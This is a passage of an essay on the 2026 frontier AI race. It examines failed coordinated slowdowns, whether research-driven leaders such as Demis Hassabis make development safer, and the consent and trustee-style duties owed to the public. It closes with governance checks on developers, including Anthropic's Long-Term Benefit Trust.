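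Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, as his argument about liability would suggest. He thinks a developer gains by taking time over safety, whether or not its rivals do the same. If he is right, the payoff table is wrong and developers don't need to coordinate. Otherwise, the other leaders know that at least one competitor has declined to join a coordinated slowdown, and they must lower their estimates of q.

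The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were no more encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.

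### What changed by December

OpenAI paused training again in September and Anthropic delayed its next model, but they acted separately, and both kept releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that the two companies said they meant to slow down, not stop. Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of training, since companies may have trained these models before September and a slowdown would take months to show. Even so, the leaders' agreement had not produced a joint pause.

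Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a developer slowing down without waiting for its competitors. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the decision, which makes the delay better evidence of sincerity than a pause after an accident would be. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and losing that much time would halve a three-month lead. The company has spent the time on security and alignment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

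Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay Anthropic accepts alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept together with its rivals. This is consistent with preferring a joint pause and doubting that the others will join, though a cynic could call it hypocrisy.

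The evaluators have made some progress. Six researchers from METR have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico, but Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. This matters for the race because an evaluator who finds that Anthropic is following its own rules can reassure the public by saying so, but to change OpenAI's behaviour the evaluator has to convince OpenAI, the company from which Anthropic most wants to keep its secrets. Eleven weeks after Altman and Amodei had agreed in public, OpenAI's November essay acknowledged that the company still often did not know how careful its rivals were.

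Amodei's answer is legislation, which would bind developers even if they do not trust each other. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects, according to Freedom Bunker, that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would protect the incumbents. Others find the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. Until it does, each developer has to guess what the others will do. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and by then its rivals will have had at least a month to match the delay or take advantage of it.

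## Whether leaders driven by research make the race safer

An AI race is less dangerous when developers mind losing less, so it seems sensible to want leaders who care about something other than winning. Research-driven leaders are the obvious candidates. A research-driven leader heads an AI developer and says their main aim is scientific discovery, not profit or market share.

1. Such a leader wants knowledge more than market share, and so will accept delay.
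2. The leader understands the risks after a career spent on the technology.
3. The leader has enough power in the company to act on that understanding.

The argument depends on all three, since a leader who sees the danger but cannot overrule an employer does not make anyone safer. Demis Hassabis is the best test case, because if the argument fails for him, it is unlikely to hold for a leader with weaker scientific credentials. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and ran it until August 2026, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

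### What Hassabis wants

Hassabis told TIME in 2025 that he identified as "a scientist first and foremost", and some of his early choices support this. According to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, when he was a teenager a video-game company offered him a million pounds to skip university, but he went to Cambridge. In *The Infinity Machine*, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby writes that Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing.

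Hassabis's test for AGI is also a scientific problem. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

At an event in London in April 2026, someone asked Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis. Mallaby, who had talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and to 100 people around him, said he was very confident that "his values are good" and that "his primary motivation is scientific discovery" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*).

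Mallaby's verdict is better evidence of Hassabis's motives than anything Hassabis says about himself. The Council on Foreign Relations' page about the book, *The Infinity Machine*, notes that Mallaby drew on detractors as well, including Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's estranged co-founder. Mallaby still had a book to sell, was sitting next to its subject, and may have come to like a man whose cooperation he depended on. His verdict also doesn't show that Hassabis's motives make anyone safer.

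DeepMind's release of AlphaFold is the best-known act that fits the verdict. Working out a protein's shape used to take years of laboratory work, but AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's chemical sequence. After AlphaFold had effectively solved the problem in 2020, Hassabis's colleague John Jumper mentioned that it could predict millions of structures in a month. "Why don't we just do that?" Hassabis asked, according to Mint. DeepMind eventually gave scientists more than 200 million structures for free.

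A leader who cared only about profit might have sold access to the protein structures. But they were not part of Google's main business, so giving them away did not hurt it. DeepMind was less generous once Hassabis had a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, that could profit from the work. The two companies published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code. After scientists protested, the companies released the code that November for non-commercial use only.

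The release of the protein shapes is also evidence of Hassabis's generosity rather than his patience. He saw something worth knowing and wanted it done at once. The list was unlikely to do anyone much harm, so the decision to release it didn't test whether he would delay a discovery because it was dangerous.

### Curiosity and the wish to be first

A leader driven only by curiosity should have almost no enmity toward rivals, in Armstrong's sense, because a discovery is just as interesting when somebody else makes it. But scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so a researcher who wants to be the discoverer can mind losing as much as someone competing for sales.

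Hassabis seems to have both motives. He kept a foosball table at work and challenged colleagues to beat him, and when one finally did, he said, "It's like my soul is on fire!" In Mallaby's account, he wants to surpass Newton and Einstein, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel whom the military trains to save humanity. Someone who expects to save humanity cannot easily let another developer go first. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) quotes Mallaby's summary of the classic criticism, that Hassabis is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby thought this was normal for successful founders. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry about a race among such founders.

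Hassabis would have preferred no race. He told The Guardian in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer" and been used for more work like AlphaFold. He has also said he would have liked researchers to build AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, a laboratory that more than 20 countries fund jointly. In Mallaby's account, he imagined elite scientists gathering in a secluded research centre to build superintelligence safely. This plan would have removed the race by putting everyone on one team, probably with Hassabis near the head of it, so it is consistent with both a love of science and a wish to be in charge.

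Hassabis gave a more reassuring answer in October, when an interviewer asked him directly what it would take to win. He replied that winning meant "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely", which doesn't require Google to get there first.

### Knowing the risks

The easiest premise to accept is that leaders driven by research understand the risks. According to *The many challenges of AI safety*, Hassabis met his scientific co-founder, Shane Legg, at a lecture where Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI might be cleverer than people and start to threaten them. In 2023 Hassabis signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In London in April he described a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI safely "over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race.

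Leaders who recognize a danger still have to decide what to do about it. In October 2026 Hassabis argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Shortly before, he had reportedly warned in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The Free Press Journal noted the tension between the two statements.

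The two statements are compatible if he wants better standards now and detailed laws later. But he also expects AGI within two to three years, so if legislators wait for a settled understanding of it, AGI may arrive first.

Distinguished researchers also disagree about the danger, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun do, so a company that put a researcher in charge could get a leader with either view.

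### The attempts to bind Google

Hassabis tried for years to limit what Google could do with DeepMind's work. According to *The many challenges of AI safety*, his terms for selling the company in 2014 included a ban on military use and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. The terms meant giving up some freedom in advance, and he asked for them before the public had much interest in AI ethics.

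DeepMind's safety oversight began badly. In 2015 it held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year they were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt double-crossed by them.

From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis pressed Google's leaders for an independent safety board in a secret campaign called Project Mario. Axios reports that he and Suleyman also persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to release it. Google kept DeepMind, and a separate outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's work with hospitals ended after Google absorbed the health team.

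The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know what they are*, a review of the biography, counts that panel among several failed governance experiments, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board and Hassabis's hope for something like CERN.

Project Mario is good evidence about his motives, because he kept it secret and so could not have been doing it for his reputation. The evidence is imperfect, since an independent DeepMind would also have left him with more power. The project is also strong evidence that his influence was limited. He had a famous laboratory, a billionaire's pledge and staff whom Google badly wanted to keep, and he still could not get a board that might overrule his employer.

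The ban on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the explanation. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Staff in London began campaigning for a union. Google has declined to recognise it voluntarily but has offered talks through the UK's conciliation service.

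Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work as the world changed, or he may have defended a decision he could not prevent. Outsiders cannot tell which, because an executive who loses an argument inside a company usually defends the result in public. Either way, the 2014 terms no longer protected the people who had taken comfort from them.

### After ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told TIME that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". That April, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of catching up. Ahmed reports that Hassabis's response to ChatGPT's launch was "This is war". About five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

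Hassabis did not start this stage of the race. Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, and he concludes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Research-driven leaders are supposed to be useful when incentives discourage caution, but Hassabis's preference for keeping AI in the laboratory did not last once a competitor had released a product.

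The pressure affected his staff too. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and said colleagues were pushing themselves hard because they felt behind in a race. Tired people trying to catch up are less likely to ask for another month of tests.

In 2026, Google missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. These delays are evidence of the patience that the argument predicts only if the company's leaders chose them. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, which had become the most valuable use of AI, and none of them mentioned caution.

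Hassabis's love of research may have contributed to the delay in a different way. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, argued that Google had to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn to simulate how an environment behaves. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes him as saying that Hassabis thought this research was more important to his long-term goal, even if it mattered less competitively. If Shipper is right, Hassabis did put knowledge ahead of market share, but this gave Google a different research programme with no obvious gain in safety.

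### The change of August 2026

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said nobody had forced him out when he gave up running Google DeepMind on 5 August. It reports that he had been passing responsibility for Gemini to Koray Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive rather than a visionary scientist. Hassabis partly confirmed this in his message to staff, writing that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

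So the first premise undermines the third. Someone who loves science more than business will probably dislike running a business, and someone who dislikes it less will end up deciding when to release a model. Hassabis acted as a research-driven leader would under this argument, and he lost daily control of the models as a result.

Kavukcuoglu is also a researcher, who started DeepMind's deep learning team and worked on the system that taught itself to play Atari games. But he does not have the title of chief executive, and three engineers told Nolan that this drew the laboratory further into Google and took away some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

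Despite that autonomy, Google had recently disbanded the AlphaFold team, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). In his message announcing the changes, Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", and one Google executive told Albergotti that colleagues expected the new management to speed up AI development.

Hassabis remains an adviser, and he may influence governments more now that he has more time for it than he did as an executive. But anyone who relied on him to hold back a dangerous Gemini model now has to decide whether to trust Kavukcuoglu to do it.

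The same thing can happen to any plan that depends on one leader. Suppose a leader has a 15 per cent chance each year of leaving or losing control of the important decisions. The chance that the leader is still making those decisions after three years, about when Hassabis expects AGI, is 0.85³, or 61 per cent. If an observer is 90 per cent sure that this leader would act well, the chance that the leader is still in control and acts well is only about 55 per cent. Getting to know the leader better can raise the observer's confidence, but not the chance that the leader stays in control.

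### "Too sweet"

Scientists' curiosity may make the race worse, because it gives them a reason to build. In 2015, when he worked for Google, Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

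He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, saw the same thing at Los Alamos. He had joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He left after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that they most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the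 bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

The comparison is awkward for AI leaders because most of them give a reason like Rotblat's, that someone worse will otherwise build the technology first. At Los Alamos that reason disappeared, but the work went on because by then the scientists had other reasons to finish. If all of Google's rivals stopped tomorrow, a leader racing only out of fear would stop too, but one who wanted to know the answer might continue.

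AI also differs from many sciences, such as astronomy, in that its researchers build what they study. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis called AI "an engineering science", in which researchers combine scientific work with hard engineering. He told his colleague James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that he has always been fascinated by the question of what an ordinary computer can and cannot model, and what the answer would reveal about the nature of reality. The natural way to investigate this is to build a more capable system and see what it can do.

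Curiosity gives a leader a reason for caution, because nobody learns anything after a catastrophe, but only for a limited amount of it. A leader who cares only about what AGI will discover might have 30 years left to enjoy it. Each year of delay would take away one of those years but reduce the chance of a disaster that would end all discovery. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a society that expects to last another 1,000 years. The risk figures are hypothetical.

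| Delay | Chance of disaster | Expected years of discovery for the leader | Expected years for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 27.0 | 900 |
| 1 year | 5% | 27.6 | 949 |
| 2 years | 4% | 26.9 | 958 |
| 3 years | 3.5% | 26.1 | 962 |

The leader waits one year before building, while society would rather wait at least three. Hassabis says he cares about far more than his own curiosity, and a leader who does will wait longer than this one. But that extra patience comes from concern for other people, and a chief executive without a science degree can have just as much of it.

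Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company after 27 years, on the same day Hassabis changed jobs, to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Nolan reported Dean as saying that being outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. This is the freedom scientists should have, according to the argument. Engadget reported that Discovery Loop will use it to build AI that improves itself with little or no human help. Dean may do this carefully and to everyone's benefit, but a month later Dario Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

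### How fear of DeepMind created its rivals

DeepMind's lead also drew competitors into the race. After failing to buy the company in 2014, Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name. Mallaby told Persuasion that Musk and Sam Altman's early discussions about founding OpenAI were all about responsibility and "being more safe than DeepMind", which he called "a competitive safety thing". Some of OpenAI's researchers later left to found Anthropic, again because they thought they could be more careful.

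If Mallaby is right about Hassabis's values, some of this fear was misplaced. The fear still helped produce two more frontier developers. A leader's good motives calm a race only if rivals believe in them, and Musk was not reassured even after meeting Hassabis, investing in his company and attending his safety meeting.

Hassabis is only partly to blame for that. Musk also feared Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Mallaby thinks Musk resented losing DeepMind. But people who distrust a giant company will also distrust a research-driven leader who needs its money.

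### Compared with whom

Defenders of research-driven leaders can fairly reply that Hassabis should be compared with whoever would likely have run Google's AI work after 2014 instead, not with a perfect leader. If he had accepted Facebook's offer, DeepMind would have belonged to Zuckerberg, who now sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown, while Hassabis supported one in September. Another executive might not have asked Google for an ethics board, and might have kept AlphaFold's predictions for paying customers.

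This reply is persuasive for the years after 2015, when several well-funded groups were trying to build AGI, but weaker for DeepMind's founding. Hassabis told the audience in London that in 2010 "nothing was working", and that he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He was talking partly about hiring British talent that American companies had overlooked. Even so, without Hassabis in 2010, there may have been a few more years in which hardly anyone tried to build AGI, rather than a less careful leader in his place.

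Scientists have also led many of the calls for caution. Leo Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Harry Truman in July 1945 over the use of the bomb. Rotblat spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract. These cases are good evidence that a love of discovery can coexist with a conscience. But none of these four men was in charge of the decision he objected to. Rotblat, Hinton and Turner had to leave before they could act fully on their consciences, and Szilard's petition did not reach Truman before the bombs fell.

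Biologists did better in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed safety guidelines the following February, even though they were curious and had careers to make. But they worked mostly in universities, relied on public grants and had no investors who would lose billions if a rival went first. Asilomar suggests that researchers will accept delay when their institutions let them, which leaves a scientist who runs a company in much the same position as Hassabis.

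### Separating the leader from the company

Most of what Google DeepMind did under Hassabis could be explained in at least two ways, by his motives or by Google's, because they wanted some of the same things. The handover in August offers a chance to distinguish these explanations, since the person in charge changed while the company and its competitors stayed the same.

The comparison has to account for changes at other companies. Suppose Google tested new models for an average of ten weeks before release under Hassabis and seven weeks under Kavukcuoglu. If competitors cut testing from eight weeks to six over the same period, the race probably accounts for two of the three lost weeks, and the change of leader for at most about one. Google's burst of Gemini 4 releases in the autumn is weaker evidence than a change in testing would be, because training had begun before Hassabis stepped aside.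 He had also been handing over for a year, so comparing July with September would miss much of any difference he made.

Records of disagreements would be more informative. Project Mario is the clearest known case in which Hassabis and Google disagreed and Google got its way. Emails or minutes showing that he had asked Pichai to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, and that Pichai had agreed without being forced to by an accident or a regulator, would be strong evidence that a research-driven leader can slow a company down. If Pichai had repeatedly refused such requests, that would suggest Hassabis's influence was limited to the choice of research projects.

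Another comparison is between one leader's behavior in different jobs. Amodei was a senior research leader at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and then ran Anthropic when it held back its first Claude model in 2022. He may have behaved differently because he had more power, or because the models had become more capable. Hassabis still runs Isomorphic Labs with a chief executive's authority. Patience there would prove little, because drug companies can't sell a medicine until regulators have seen its trial results.

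## Whether trustworthy leaders would still need consent and outside checks

If every private record came out and showed that a leader had put safety ahead of profit whenever the two conflicted, the public would have good reason to believe in that leader's motives. But the people at risk would still have had no say in the decisions, and they could do nothing if the leader changed or left.

### Asking the passengers

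In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift for a ship. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try it. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman's product would do far more good than saving five minutes, but the possible loss was also vastly greater, and nobody could estimate the risk reliably. The driver also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

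OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't justify the decision to release it, just as a safe landing wouldn't justify the driver's decision to jump the bridge. His motives don't matter either, because even a driver who loves his passengers has no right to make the jump without asking them.

Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of disaster, far less than the risk of crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that figure seriously but wouldn't forbid a release for that reason alone, because philosophers still dispute how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. He put his own at 2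 per cent, because he hopes AI might save humanity from other dangers.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. The total risk from several developers might therefore be more than Aaronson would accept, even if he could accept each developer's decision.

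Doctors ask for informed consent, which any patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this idea can be applied to AI. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project could go ahead. Without a veto, people could not opt out, so the arrangement would not be informed consent. He asks instead for the collective consent of voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue and the electorate understands it. In 2025, he thought no country had come close to this.

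Defenders of the companies can reply that governments lack such consent too. David Hume argued in 1748 that staying in a country does not amount to agreeing to be governed. He compared people who stay to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Governments build nuclear weapons and set speed limits without asking everyone an accident could kill. Even a perfect American referendum on AI would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people.

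This is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimous consent, but it doesn't make a company equivalent to an elected government. Voters can dismiss a government that takes too many risks, and courts can overturn some of its decisions between elections. Foreigners have neither check, so the reply is stronger in their case.

Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A year's delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by more than one in 800, because a one in 800 chance of killing everyone also amounts to 10 million expected deaths. Most people who fear extinction would say that a year of safety work could easily do that, and most who think the fear absurd would disagree. People may also differ in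 the risks they accept, as when a dying patient would take a chance that her healthy daughter would refuse. Neither going ahead nor waiting will have everyone's consent, so the important questions are who decides and whether anyone else can challenge the decision.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because even if the master never interferes, he could do so whenever he liked. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere at will in choices the other could otherwise make, without having to consider the other's interests. He later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband grants nearly all her wishes, but the law of the time lets him forbid almost any of them, so she can do as she pleases only while he is willing to let her.

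A start-up whose product runs on another company's model is in a similar position. The company could raise its prices, change how the model behaves or cut off access. A kind chief executive might do none of these things, but the start-up's founders would probably still hesitate to criticise him in public. They can reduce his power over them by moving to a rival's model. Competition between developers gives no such protection to someone who might die because of a release, since switching developers would not remove the risk.

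The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object to this view of freedom. They hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so someone who will almost certainly be left alone has lost very little of it. On their view, a leader whose motives were known to be good would hardly threaten anyone's freedom. This is persuasive for a decision the leader makes tomorrow, but less so for one the company makes in five years, because the probability of interference then depends on whether the leader is still at the company, has the same motives and can still decide what it does.

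Pettit thinks police officers and judges can interfere with people constantly without dominating them, if those people share control over how the officials use their powers, for instance by voting and by challenging decisions before someone independent. A kinder leader would therefore not solve the problem he describes. The people exposed to a model would need to be able to appeal to someone its developer did not control.

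### What a trustee owes

Anthropic told investors that its seven founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A steward controls something on behalf of others and is expected to put their interests first. The closest legal equivalent is a trustee, who holds property for other people. A trustee must serve them loyally and account to them for the property, and a court can remove a trustee who fails to do so.

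English judges made the duty of loyalty strict in *Keech v Sandford* in 1726. A trustee held a lease on the profits of a market for a child. When the lease expired, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not accuse the trustee of fraud, but ordered him to give the child the lease and the profits. He thought the trustee should have let the lease lapse rather than take it, because few children would get a renewal if their trustees could profit from a refusal.

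The trustee could fairly have said that the child would never have got the lease, and that someone else would have taken it if he had not. AI leaders similarly argue that a worse developer would build the technology if they did not. They may be right, as the trustee may have been. The court ignored the excuse because a trustee knows far more about such a deal than a child does, and a dishonest trustee could make the same excuse. The rule therefore works without anyone having to discover the trustee's motives.

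No frontier developer's leaders have a duty this strict. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trustee who balanced a child's interests against those of his own investors would break the law. OpenAI's directors come closer on paper, because they may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Google and Meta are ordinary companies rather than public benefit corporations.

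Anthropic's duty of balance is also hard for outsiders to enforce. The company is incorporated in Delaware, where directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public simply because they have an interest in its purpose. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the price Anthropic set in November, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. People injured by a model may be able to sue for the injury, but they cannot sue to make the directors give their interests more weight.

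A beneficiary can ask a trustee for the accounts. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. Anthropic had to disclose much more to the public when it went public, including what its founders own. OpenAI does not have to make those disclosures because it has stayed private.

Courts can remove even an honest trustee when the beneficiaries' welfare requires it. AI leaders differ most from trustees on this point. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangements with Zuckerberg's and Musk's. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. The Straits Times reports that, before the August settlement, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's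 annual meetings and the company resisted them. Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

Altman and Dario Amodei both answer to boards that their shareholders do not fully control. But OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic's founders have votes that do not depend on how many shares they own and that nobody can dilute, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic warned investors that this could make it harder for shareholders to vote directors out.

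The comparison with trustees is unfair in one respect, because these leaders built companies rather than being handed a finished technology to look after. Investors would not have put so much money into Anthropic if its directors had been forbidden to consider investors' returns. That is a good reason not to hold the leaders to all of a trustee's duties, and for them to be careful about calling themselves stewards, since the public may assume that stewards have those duties.

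### After the founders

A founder's successor does not necessarily share the founder's character, whereas a new trustee takes on the same duties as the last one. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed plan for what happens as its founders leave. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use their special share, which lasts as long as at least three of them remain in the group. If the same rule applies when only three are left, two people will direct more than half the votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the current seven, are siblings.

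Once that share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Replacing a majority of directors through ordinary elections would then take two years. This protects the company from a hostile buyer, but it may also protect the founders' successors if they turn out to be careless.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is meant to outlast the founders. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so they can pass on complacency as well as good standards. The Standard also describes what would happen if someone who did not care about the mission acquired the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but they would decide what those provisions required, and that person would have chosen most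 of the directors.

### Six checks

To work regardless of a leader's motives, a check must be carried out by people the leader cannot choose or dismiss. They must be able to see problems, and someone has to be able to act on what they find.

| Check | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Its own trustees | What Anthropic tells it, with advance notice of some decisions | Nothing directly, but it elects and removes most directors |
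| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Whatever the developer lets them see | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody | What they come across at work | Nothing, unless an official or the public acts |
| White House accord | The developer | Internal controls and audit reports | The board's own committee can demand repairs |
| Illinois's audit law | Normally the developer, under a legal duty | What the auditor needs to examine | Nothing by the audit alone |
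| European Commission | National governments and the European Parliament | Documents and the model itself | Sale or release of a model in the EU |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment". Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in the summer of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists three other trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's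 *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

The trustees are distinguished, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees don't need to be able to test a model themselves, as long as they will recognise when they need an expert to do it and can hire one.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. To stop a release, they would have to learn of the danger, replace directors who disagreed with them, and wait for the new board to overrule or dismiss him. This could take weeks, while a decision about a model may take days.

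The trust has also not always held its majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, including both Amodeis. Anthropic's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have won a tied vote on releasing a model because the trustees had not filled the seat.

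Critics have worried more about who can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's designers had confirmed that a large enough majority of stockholders had such a power, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but described this investor power as a kill switch.

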